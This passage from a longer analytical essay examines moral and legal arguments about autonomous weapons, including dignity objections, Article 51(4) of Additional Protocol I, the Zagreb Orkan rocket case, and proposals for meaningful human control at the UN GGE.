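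The first premise is open to doubt. Orend treats right intention as a condition for a state going to war and does not list it among the rules for conduct during the war. Defenders of the premise can point to Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about the soldier's state of mind. Still, it seems natural to say that the racist soldier has a bad character but does nothing wrong when he shoots a lawful target.

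Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred or revenge, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* adds that sending machines can preserve human life.

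Another reply is that the commander can supply the reasons. Susanne Burri, a philosopher quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, holds that a machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious officer deploys it only where the conditions for permissible killing are easy to identify. This works well for a radar-hunting munition over a plateau where the officer has a good reason to attack any enemy air-defence radar, but badly for a machine that has to decide which people in a town are fighters. The officer's reason for attacking fighters doesn't settle whether a particular man is one.

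Better control would not answer the reasons argument. A munition with a flawless abort link still has no reason of its own for choosing one radar crew over another. The argument can count in favour of the less controllable weapon. Purves and his co-authors accept that it counts against a landmine that chooses its victims but not against an ordinary landmine, which chooses nobody. They do not conclude that armies should use ordinary mines, because a mine that can tell soldiers from civilians would be better in other respects. Their argument is a serious reason against autonomous weapons, but they allow that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

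### Death by sensor match

Heyns's version of the dignity argument is less flexible. He asked whether it might be wrong for machines to decide whom to kill even if they complied with the law and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no other consideration could justify them. His argument has four steps:

1. Before anyone is killed, a human being must deliberate about using lethal force and accept the moral cost of the death.
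2. A machine cannot do this, because it has no morality and is not itself mortal.
3. When a machine decides whom to kill, no human being has deliberated about that death.
4. The killing is therefore wrong, even if the victim is an enemy fighter.

Heyns also reported the philosopher Peter Asaro's legal argument that IHL implicitly requires a human being to make the decision to use lethal force. Asaro argued that without that decision, every killing is arbitrary, even if the machine has picked the right person. Heyns compared this with the reluctance of legal systems to try people in their absence. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a human life because they are not living beings.

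Critics doubt that the dignity objection applies only to autonomous weapons. Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, argued in 2016 that a threatened civilian's dignity does not obviously depend on whether the bomb comes from an autonomous weapon or a crewed aircraft. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist critical of autonomous weapons, accepted in 2019 that they can offend against dignity in several ways, but said other weapons can too. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone, partly because the word has several meanings.

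Artillery is a good test of this criticism. Gunners who fire at map coordinates may know nothing about the individuals they kill. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that someone at least decided to attack the people at that place. But an officer who launches a munition against any radar in a map square has also made a decision, and can think beforehand about the crews who may die. The difference from artillery is clearer when a machine searches a town for individuals who match a profile, because its users may have given no thought to anyone like the person it kills.

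Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argues that the disrespect lies in how the attacker relates to the target. He draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that even an enemy must be treated as a person, and says an attacker who lets a machine choose the victims does not relate to them in this way. This objection is separate from his better-known argument that nobody could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Skerker and colleagues reply that a machine much better than soldiers at sparing civilians might satisfy Nagel's concerns better than soldiers do. They also note that weapons usually regarded as evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause needless suffering, while a bullet fired by a machine need not hurt more than any other.

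Skerker and colleagues then try to defend the objection by appealing to a contract between combatants. On their account, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a life. A commander cannot pass that permission on to a machine, so using one breaks the contract. This explains why a soldier might object to being attacked by a robot but not by an enemy gunner. But the argument depends on the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have equal rights, and it is hard to show that real soldiers accept such a contract, or that its terms allow a cruise missile but not a Harpy.

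Simpson and Müller expect the feeling of disrespect to fade as people become used to robots, much as shoppers became used to self-checkout machines. They note that few people now consider artillery dishonourable. They may well be right, but people can also become used to things that are wrong, so the prediction does not refute the objection.

Heyns's argument, like the reasons argument, applies even to a perfectly controllable machine. An officer might know in advance that the machine would kill only enemy soldiers in a certain valley before noon, and be able to stop it at any moment, yet never deliberate about any of the soldiers it selected. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) gives control a larger role. It describes predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human intentions with the consequences of an attack. On this view, better control could preserve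 some of the human agency that dignity requires.

### The case for autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Machines would have no instinct for self-preservation, so they could hold their fire until someone shot at them. Heyns took this argument seriously. He agreed that machines would not normally act out of panic, revenge or prejudice, and added that robots do not rape.

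Arkin judges autonomous weapons against the average soldier, not against moral perfection. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* explains that he relies mainly on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006. Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks each of a robot's attacks against coded legal rules before it happens and blocks any that would break the rules.

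The survey is good evidence that soldiers behave badly, but it doesn't show that machines would behave better. The governor can apply a rule against attacking civilians only if the rest of the system has recognised them as civilians, and a machine that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will attack him even though it feels no anger. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also questions the general claim that technology will make war more humane, on the grounds that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation to civilians.

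Obeying the law may also be too low a standard. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that perfect compliance would still allow wrongful killing "on a massive scale", because there are good reasons for the law to permit some killings that are morally wrong. On the revisionist view, for example, an invader's machine could lawfully kill thousands of soldiers who were justly defending their homes, though the invader's human soldiers would wrong them just as much by killing them. Heyns worried instead that an army of machines built to meet the legal minimum would never show more mercy than the law demands, as human soldiers sometimes do.

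Although Strawser helped write the reasons argument, he provided another part of the case for autonomous weapons. In 2010 he proposed a principle of unnecessary risk, under which someone who orders another person to do something good should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to potentially lethal danger for no benefit. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a soldier can, the commander should not send the soldier. Strawser used the principle to argue that armed forces have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft where these work as well as crewed ones.

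Strawser's principle supports removing the crew more clearly than removing human decisions. A pilot in a distant control room is already safe, so letting the aircraft choose its own targets adds little protection. It adds more if the enemy can jam the pilot's link to the aircraft and the only alternative is a crewed aircraft. Even then, the principle does not permit commanders to make the world worse or act unjustly to protect their troops. Simpson and Müller reject the view that an army may increase the danger to civilians to protect its soldiers.

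These benefits mean that opponents also bear a burden of proof. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to develop the weapons even if one ignores arms races, cost and military advantage, and that the case for a ban must outweigh them. If Arkin is right about a particular weapon, refusing to use it will lead to avoidable deaths, but so will using it if he is wrong. In 2013 Heyns placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to use such weapons.

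### Whether soldiers are controllable

If it is wrong to release force that one cannot control, it may seem wrong to send soldiers into battle. Commanders cannot predict everything their soldiers will do, and soldiers panic, misunderstand orders and commit crimes. MacIntosh goes further and argues that using robots would serve the rule of law, because we could build them to enforce the law without bias, whereas we have to accept people with their biases.

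The moral requirement cannot be total control, because no army could have total control over its soldiers. But soldiers are controllable in ways that many weapons are not. A commander can tell a platoon about a ceasefire in one sentence, and the platoon will understand how it applies to a situation nobody planned for. If the radio fails, a soldier who sees a bus pull up beside the target can hold fire without an order. A munition can do this only if engineers anticipated the bus and the software recognises it.

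Soldiers also differ from one another, but their errors are not fully independent, because a criminal order or a false intelligence report can mislead a whole unit. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Some soldiers refused to take part, however, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. A thousand munitions with the same software would not vary in this way. Engineers could reduce the problem by giving groups of munitions different software, though separate teams may train it on the same data and reproduce the same flaw.

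My Lai also shows why complete control over an armed force is not always desirable. Thompson was able to intervene because his side did not fully control him. A force of perfectly obedient machines would carry out a massacre as reliably as a lawful attack, and Heyns feared that governments could use such machines against their own people. A weapon that refused illegal orders might prevent such abuses, but its software would need to recognise those orders, and its users would have to accept that it might refuse lawful ones too.

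### An accurate weapon beyond control

The arguments lead to different conclusions about a weapon that is uncontrollable but more accurate than troops. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, troops would strike 20 wrong targets and an autonomous weapon would strike 10 on average. However, nobody can stop the weapon once it is launched, and its users cannot predict where the errors will occur.

Because the weapon halves the average risk, Simpson and Müller's first condition appears to favour it, but their second may still rule it out. If engineers could feasibly add an abort link that would reduce the 10 wrong strikes to 6, leaving it out would impose an unjustified risk. The case for using an uncontrollable weapon is therefore strongest when nobody could make it more controllable without losing the accuracy that justifies its use.

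The weapon's errors may also be unfairly distributed, even if it makes fewer on average. Suppose the attacks take place around 20 villages, and troops would make one wrong strike in each. The weapon makes only 10 wrong strikes, but all in one village, where it mistakes an unusual type of tractor for a missile launcher. If nobody could have known which village this would be, each village faced a lower risk beforehand, and its residents might reasonably have accepted the weapon. If testers knew about the tractor, or could easily have found out, the users have raised the risk for some people to reduce it for others, and the residents of that village have a strong complaint.

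Purves and his co-authors could accept this weapon if it reduced errors enough. If Heyns was right that the objection to machine decisions overrides everything else, he would have to prefer the troops, even though they would make 10 more wrong strikes. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can still treat dignity as one consideration among several, as Sharkey recommends.

### Where no civilians are present

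Many critics accept some uses of autonomous weapons away from civilians. Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* that the usual criticisms do not show that constrained uses against particular kinds of target would be unethical. However, he thinks use against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

Using a weapon where there are no civilians removes most of the risk argument, but only if the weapon stays there. A biological agent released in an empty desert can still reach a city. An autonomous aircraft with several hours of fuel could also leave the battlefield if its boundary is unreliable. People who call a weapon acceptable because no civilians are nearby are therefore usually assuming that its users can control at least where it operates and for how long.

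Some soldiers on the battlefield may also have regained their protection from attack by surrendering or being badly wounded. A machine that cannot recognise this imposes the same kind of risk on them as on civilians. On the revisionist view, soldiers fighting for a just cause never lost that protection.

The reasons and dignity arguments apply in full to a machine that targets soldiers in an empty desert, because they concern how it selects the people it kills, whoever they are. They have much less force against weapons that attack only objects, which is one reason the ICRC proposes a separate ban on weapons that target people. But many military objects have people inside. An autonomous torpedo that sinks a crewed submarine kills the crew without selecting any of them individually. A ship's gun that destroys a missile over an empty sea kills nobody, so none of the three arguments applies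 to it.

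## The legal ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited

The moral objection to releasing weapons whose effects nobody can limit has a counterpart in treaty law that is much older than AI. In 1907 states agreed that a drifting sea mine must become harmless soon after its users lose control of it. In 1977 they adopted a general rule in Additional Protocol I that prohibits attacks with any weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that this rule already makes them illegal.

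### Mines that must become harmless

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, and some broke loose and kept sinking civilian boats after the war. States responded with *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). It bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them stop controlling them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks its mooring, and a torpedo must do so if it misses its target.

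Mines that stay anchored may remain live for longer, but those who lay them must take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit.

The convention has large gaps. It applies only if every country fighting the war has joined it, and states whose mines fell short of the rules only had to convert them as soon as possible. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that respond to a ship's magnetism or noise. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

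The CCW's mine protocol, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered on land by aircraft or artillery can stay active, since an army cannot easily fence them off. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs out, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

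If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120. If 1,000 do remain and none explode later, the backup must disable at least 990 of them. Testers can check such limits. If they monitored 3,000 mines and found none working after 120 days, they could be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/n rule, that the mines met the 1-in-1,000 limit.

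An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can either meet the same limits or mark the area, guard it, fence civilians out and clear the mines before leaving. The protocol therefore allows human supervision in place of a timer. But if enemy action drives the army out, it no longer has to guard or clear the mines. The enemy must then protect civilians from them only as far as feasible, so long-lived mines can end up unguarded. The rule is also looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

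### What Article 51(4) prohibits

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines three kinds of them. The definition covers "means" of combat, which are weapons, and "methods", which are ways of using them.

Clause (a) covers attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, however accurate the weapon is. A gunner who fires a precise howitzer into a town without choosing a target violates this clause.

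Clause (b) covers attacks with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The V-1 flying bomb is an example. Its launch crew might have aimed at a barracks, but they had no good reason to expect to hit it.

Article 51(4)(c) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks using a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, even if the attack is accurately aimed at a military target. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* gives the example of biological weapons, taken from a US Air Force pamphlet. Attackers can release a pathogen at a military base, but they may be unable to stop the infection from spreading to civilians.

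The definition ends with a condition that applies to all three clauses. The attack must, as a result, be "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction". An attack with a wildly inaccurate rocket does not meet this condition if the rocket can only hit empty sea or an enemy warship.

Clause (c) is the hardest to apply because it refers to limits, such as proportionality, without listing them. The ICRC concedes that the clause "begs the question as to what those limitations are", but finds that state practice points to weapons whose effects are uncontrollable "in time and space". That description fits weapons such as drifting mines and germs, but it gives little guidance on a weapon that stays inside its boundary and hits the wrong object there.

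The ban on indiscriminate attacks is stricter than the duty to take precautions. That duty covers only feasible precautions, whereas the ICRC (2020) describes the prohibitions on indiscriminate attacks as "absolute and not subject to feasibility". An officer whose data link is jammed might argue that a second check of the target was not feasible, but that is no defence if the officer had no way of limiting the weapon's effects in the first place.

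### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Customary law bans weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", in the wording of The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Nobody may use such a weapon, even against enemy soldiers. A rifle, by contrast, is a lawful weapon, even though shooting a civilian with it is a crime.

States can also ban or restrict weapons by treaty. The ICRC (2017) gives chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as examples of complete bans. It contrasts these with incendiary weapons, which the law restricts only in some situations, such as when aircraft drop them on a military objective among civilians. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions bind only the states that have joined them.

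Whether a weapon is unlawful by nature or only in some uses determines who has to prevent the harm. A state that reviews a weapon before buying it should reject it if it is unlawful by nature. If only some uses are unlawful, the state may field the weapon, and civilians then depend on commanders to recognise and avoid those uses.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on whether states may ever use nuclear weapons. It said that states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". It called the fundamental rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) "intransgressible" and held that they bind every state. It also held that IHL applies to future weapons, so a government cannot escape the law by arguing that it predates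 AI.

However, the judges said they could not conclude with certainty that every use of nuclear weapons would violate IHL. Some states had defended the "clean" use of small nuclear weapons, but the court noted that none had specified exactly what circumstances would justify such use, or whether it would tend to escalate into the use of larger weapons.

The judges answered, by seven votes to seven with the president's casting vote, that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to IHL. They could not decide about extreme cases of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven judges who voted against the answer had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban exists, so the tie was not a simple split between supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons.

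The opinion makes it hard to argue that an autonomous weapon with a small warhead is unlawful everywhere, since the court would not say this even about nuclear weapons. But it also shows that anyone who claims a weapon has a lawful use should be able to say where, against what and under which limits. The opinion is advisory and does not bind states, although courts and governments often rely on it.

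### The rockets fired at Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, Serb forces in Croatia fired Orkan rockets carrying cluster bombs at Zagreb on the orders of their political leader, Milan Martić, killing seven people and injuring 214. The *Rule 61 Decision* (1996) of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) confirmed the charges against Martić. It noted that no formal provision banned cluster bombs, but that the law still limits an attacker's choice and use of weapons, even against a military target.

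The Orkan is an unguided rocket. Each one fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet contained 420 pellets that could kill within ten metres. At its maximum range of 50 kilometres, the rocket can miss by about a kilometre in any direction. The launch sites were 47 to 51 kilometres from the city.

The crews had little control over where the bomblets landed, as a rough calculation shows. One rocket's bomblets cover about two of the 314 hectares in a circle with a radius of one kilometre. If a rocket was equally likely to open anywhere above that circle, it had about a 0.6 per cent chance of covering a particular building. The crew would have needed about 110 rockets for an even chance of covering the building at least once, and each rocket would have scattered about 121,000 pellets over the city.

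The Serb forces reported firing at the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport. Of these, they hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. In 2007, the ICTY's trial judges held that, given the nature of the weapon, it was irrelevant whether Zagreb contained military targets. They also inferred from the weapon's indiscriminate character, and from Martić's knowledge of its effects, that he had deliberately attacked civilians. The appeal judges upheld these findings in 2008.

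The judges did not distinguish the weapon itself from the way it was used. They found the Orkan incapable of hitting specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance", then called it an indiscriminate weapon without limiting that description to long ranges. Yet they also noted that its main military purpose is to attack soldiers and armoured vehicles, and that its error increases with range. A crew firing from much closer at a tank column in open country might direct it well enough.

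It is therefore safer to read the judgment to mean that the Orkan is indiscriminate when fired into a city from extreme range. That was enough to convict Martić. On this reading, judges assessing an autonomous weapon would consider the machine together with its surroundings and the limits its users had set.

### The argument for an existing ban

The argument that IHL already bans an autonomous weapon can be set out in four steps:

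1. IHL bans weapons whose effects their users cannot limit as the law requires.
2. To limit a weapon's effects, its users must be able to anticipate them.
3. The users of this weapon cannot anticipate its effects.
4. IHL therefore bans this weapon.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs qualifying. The first is broader than the text of Article 51(4), which bans attacks that use such weapons rather than the weapons themselves. Whether an attack is indiscriminate depends partly on where it takes place, so one attack with a weapon can be indiscriminate while another is not. The ICRC derives the customary ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from clause (b), which concerns whether anyone can direct them, and not from clause (c).

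Michael Schmitt (2013) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban confuses weapons that are unlawful in themselves with the unlawful use of lawful ones. He says that even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians has a lawful use where there are no civilians, such as attacking tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. On this view, almost no autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, likewise concludes that the crucial question is how to regulate their use.

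Schmitt's reply is a strong argument against banning autonomous weapons as a class. But like the moral case for using such weapons away from civilians, it depends on the weapon staying where its users send it. It can therefore justify weapons that cannot recognise civilians, but not weapons that nobody can confine.

A critic can add that armies do not buy weapons for use only in places without civilians, such as deserts. Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions can also be used where there are no civilians, but many states banned both completely because they decided armies would not limit them to such places. This is a good reason to negotiate a new treaty on autonomous weapons. But it also suggests that the general rule did not already ban mines and cluster munitions, or states would have had much less need for the treaties.

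The second premise is only partly true. Users must be able to anticipate the outer limits of what a weapon can do, but they need not predict its exact behaviour within those limits. For example, an officer who confines a weapon to an empty area for ten minutes needs to know only that the boundary and the timer will work and that no civilian can enter before the ten minutes are up.

Being able to anticipate harm is also not enough. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, calls the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". The crews could predict that their rockets would scatter bomblets across the city but could not confine the bomblets to a military target. This may be why the GGE's December 2025 draft requires users to be able to both anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

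The third premise is an empirical claim that cannot be true of every autonomous weapon. The usual definition covers both a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects over open sea and a swarm of drones that adapt to one another. Wood (2025) complains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the duty of distinction. The complaint is fair when critics apply evidence about the least predictable systems to all autonomous weapons.

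The premise is more plausible for a recogniser trained by machine learning and used in surroundings unlike those in its tests. Its accuracy can fall sharply there, as happened in Shaya's radar experiment. IHL does not require certainty, but if nobody can even roughly estimate such a weapon's errors near civilians, its users have no sound basis for judging whether the expected harm would be excessive.

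The argument is therefore convincing when no one can limit the weapon's effects and civilians are within reach. A critic can use it to show that a particular weapon is unlawful in a particular place. To show that the weapon is unlawful by nature, the critic must also show that there is nowhere its users could confine it.

### States outside the Protocol

Customary law also binds states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, Türkiye and India. The ICRC concludes that all three clauses of Article 51(4) have become customary law for wars both within and between states.

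The evidence is substantial. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, 77 states voted for Article 51, 16 abstained and one, France, voted against. France said that paragraph 4 was so complex that it would seriously hamper defence against an invader, but it later joined the Protocol without a reservation to the article. The ICRC also cites official statements and practice from India and the United States, and reports that it found no official practice to the contrary.

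The US government has criticised the ICRC's study of customary law for relying too heavily on military manuals and statements, and too little on what armies do in operations. This criticism matters most for clause (c), on effects that cannot be limited, because the CCW's two mine protocols omit that clause but repeat the rest of the definition. However, the Air Force pamphlet's example of biological weapons suggests that the United States has accepted the clause's basic idea.

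A state outside the Protocol therefore cannot plausibly claim a right to use weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. It can more plausibly dispute which effects it must limit, and how far. The mine protocol imposes specific figures, such as the 30-day limit for mines, only on states that have accepted it.

### Humanity and public conscience

The Martens clause, named after a Russian diplomat and lawyer, dates from an 1899 Hague convention on land warfare. Under its modern version, people in cases no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Article 1 of Additional Protocol I repeats the clause.

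On a modest reading, the clause prevents a government from arguing that anything not forbidden by a treaty is allowed. The ICJ used it this way to confirm that IHL applies to nuclear weapons. The ICTY used it in 1996 to support the ban on attacking civilians, which the court had also found in treaties and customary law. Neither court needed the clause to create a new prohibition.

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in the Martens Clause. If this is right, the moral objection about dignity could become a legal one. That objection would apply even to a machine whose effects its users could limit perfectly, which Article 51(4) does not cover.

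The ICJ's nuclear weapons opinion is a serious obstacle to this reading. The General Assembly had adopted resolutions against nuclear weapons year after year by large majorities, which is about the strongest evidence of public conscience there can be. The court accepted that the resolutions showed what a very large part of the international community wanted. But it did not accept that they proved a legal ban, because many states had voted against them or abstained. The same difficulty applies to resolutions and opinion polls against autonomous weapons. They can persuade governments to negotiate a ban, and judges might use them to interpret an unclear rule, but they probably do not make the weapons illegal on their own.

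### The radar-hunting munition in a desert and near a city

Suppose an officer wants to launch the hypothetical radar-hunting munition into a desert where reconnaissance has found an enemy air-defence unit. No civilian radar operates there, and the nearest town is 100 kilometres away. The attack appears to comply with all three clauses of Article 51(4), because the officer is attacking an identified unit, the seeker can guide the munition to a particular transmitter, and anyone the warhead could harm probably belongs to the radar's crew.

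This conclusion depends on the boundary. At 50 metres per second, the munition can fly 180 kilometres in an hour, so its fuel limit alone would not keep it away from the town. A working geofence would, even with a two-kilometre navigation error. If the enemy can jam satellite navigation so badly that the munition cannot determine its position, the designers should make it crash or self-destruct before it can reach the town.

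The munition is just as accurate near a city, so clause (b) is still not the main problem. The officer can exclude known civilian radars, such as an airport's, from the search because they stay in one place. But the enemy may move its radar next to a block of flats after launch, and if it also jams the link, nobody can call off the attack.

An officer who considers only the average number of civilian deaths can miss this danger. Suppose the radar spends a fifth of its time beside occupied buildings, where a strike would kill ten civilians, and the rest away from civilians. Each strike would kill either ten civilians or none, for an average of two, which might seem acceptable for an important radar. But if ten deaths would be excessive, the officer is accepting a one-in-five chance of an attack that nobody who knew the radar's location could lawfully order.

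Lawyers could classify that launch as indiscriminate under clause (c), or as a failure of proportionality or precautions. The classification matters because a valuable enough target can justify some civilian harm under proportionality, but cannot justify an indiscriminate attack. If the warhead is so small that even the worst strike would cause only minor harm compared with the military advantage, the officer has limited the weapon's effects, and the launch may be lawful even near the city.

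The officer could also make the munition avoid homes. If the warhead is dangerous within 200 metres, software could block attacks within that distance of any inhabited building on the munition's map. But if the navigation error is two kilometres, the excluded distance would have to be 2.2 kilometres, which could leave nothing to search on the edge of a city. Better navigation would shrink the excluded zones, but the zones would not protect people travelling on a road between them.

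The munition is therefore a lawful weapon that is much easier to use lawfully in the desert. Engineers could make it unlawful by replacing its fuel with solar power and removing its geofence, timer and abort link. It could then fly about 130,000 kilometres in a month at the same speed, more than three times around the Earth. No desert would be large enough to confine it, so Schmitt's reply would not show that it is lawful.

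## Human control as a proposed legal standard

IHL forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, but it does not say what part people must play in limiting them. Many governments and campaigners want a treaty that does. Their best-known demand is for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In 2026 the GGE argued over whether to require human control at all, what people would have to control, and whether they could exercise that control entirely in advance.

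### The origin of meaningful human control

The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. It has since described the phrase as a "placeholder" for the idea that people must keep some capacity to control force. Roff and Moyes start from the premises that machines should not apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them does not really have control, a case the word "meaningful" excludes. They explain that supporters of the concept left its details open to encourage discussion and agreement.

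Article 36 (2016) also gave a legal reason for the requirement. IHL's duties apply to each attack, but an army might call a month-long search by autonomous weapons across a whole province a single attack. One legal assessment at the start would then cover every strike. Article 36 warned that if armies stretched the word "attack" far enough, human legal judgement would become meaningless. It listed four elements of meaningful control:

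- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Proposals differed on how close to the moment of attack a person must exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that assessing proportionality requires case-by-case human judgement, which must therefore inform each decision to use force. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started instead from the control soldiers have over ordinary weapons. They called for informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. An officer could meet those conditions and still launch a weapon that finds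 its own target.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility and set two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The "system" is the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures, including any operator and data link. One way to check for tracking is to ask whether the system would act differently if a relevant fact were different, for example if a bus stood beside the target.

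Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and how it may affect others, and to realise that others may justifiably hold them responsible. The actions can trace back to an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer properly just before a crash, but the crash traces back to a sober decision to drink before driving.

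The officer who launches the hypothetical radar-hunting munition over a desert wants it to destroy enemy radars, spare everything else and stop if circumstances change. The munition attacks only when it detects a listed signal, so it tracks the first two reasons well as long as nothing else in the desert emits such a signal. If a ceasefire begins twenty minutes into the flight, the officer can send an abort command, and the system as a whole responds. But if the enemy has jammed the link and the designers let the munition continue without it, the munition continues despite the ceasefire and no longer satisfies the tracking condition it met at launch.

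Near a city, tracking may fail from the start because the munition cannot detect people and so cannot respond to them. An operator with a camera, a working link and enough time could restore tracking by responding to the people the munition cannot detect.

The tracing condition depends on what the people involved know or could have known. Suppose only the engineers know that the signal library also matches a certain civilian radar, and only the officer knows that such a radar stands in the search area. Nobody then understands that the munition may attack the civilian radar. The condition may still hold if the manual contains a warning and the officer had time to read it, because the officer was in a position to understand the risk. It fails if the manufacturer never told the army about the match.

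A weapon can meet one condition without the other. If an officer understands that a munition will not respond to the presence of bystanders, the weapon may meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. The two conditions also explain why human approval does not always amount to control. An operator who confirms each target in a few seconds, with no information to check it against, adds almost no responsiveness to the system.

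The account does not specify which reasons a weapon must respond to, or for how long. If it had to respond to every relevant reason until impact, a rifle would fail, because nobody can call back a bullet. If it had to respond only to the reasons the officer had at launch, almost any working weapon would pass. Diplomats in the GGE later disagreed over much the same question.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to enforce

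A treaty that required meaningful human control and said nothing more would not help a court decide which kinds of control were meaningful, and a government could sign it without changing anything. For example, one army might give its operators 20 seconds to approve each target, while another might give nobody a veto but confine its weapons to small areas for ten minutes at a time. Each could claim that its own control was meaningful and the other's was not.

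Supporters can answer that IHL already relies on open standards. Commanders and judges have to decide what harm is "excessive" and which precautions are "feasible", and no treaty gives figures for either. Panama told the GGE that human control is "not new or vague" after more than ten years of discussion, according to a United Nations machine transcript. This is only a partial answer, because armies and courts have given "excessive" some content by applying it to real attacks, while no court has yet applied a treaty standard of meaningful human control.

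Another way to reduce the vagueness is to grade the kinds of control. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from ICRAC, a network of academics who campaign for robot arms control, sets out levels that run from a person choosing each target to a machine attacking without human involvement. A machine that attacks unless someone vetoes it within a short time ranks near the bottom. The levels are easy to apply, but they describe the operator's role and not the weapon's surroundings. A ship's gun over empty sea would get the same low grade as a similar gun in a crowded harbour.

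The GGE's drafts combined an open standard with a list of measures, such as limits on a weapon's area and duration. The ICRC told the group that the measures set no maximum for either. States have written figures into weapons law before, for scattered mines, but a single figure would be hard to choose here because ten minutes may be safe over an empty sea and far too long in a town. A treaty could instead require users to record the area, duration and target types they set before each launch. Investigators could then check whether users had set limits and the weapon had kept to them, though they would still have to judge whether the limits were tight enough.

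### The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

A November 2024 GGE draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. "Context-appropriate" meant that the human control required would vary with the circumstances. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that states were still debating the phrase in September 2025.

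By December 2025 the draft said only that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, also moved the phrase from the part on existing IHL to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will, he did this to keep the two kinds of obligation separate. The move made it harder to argue that the phrase merely restated existing law.

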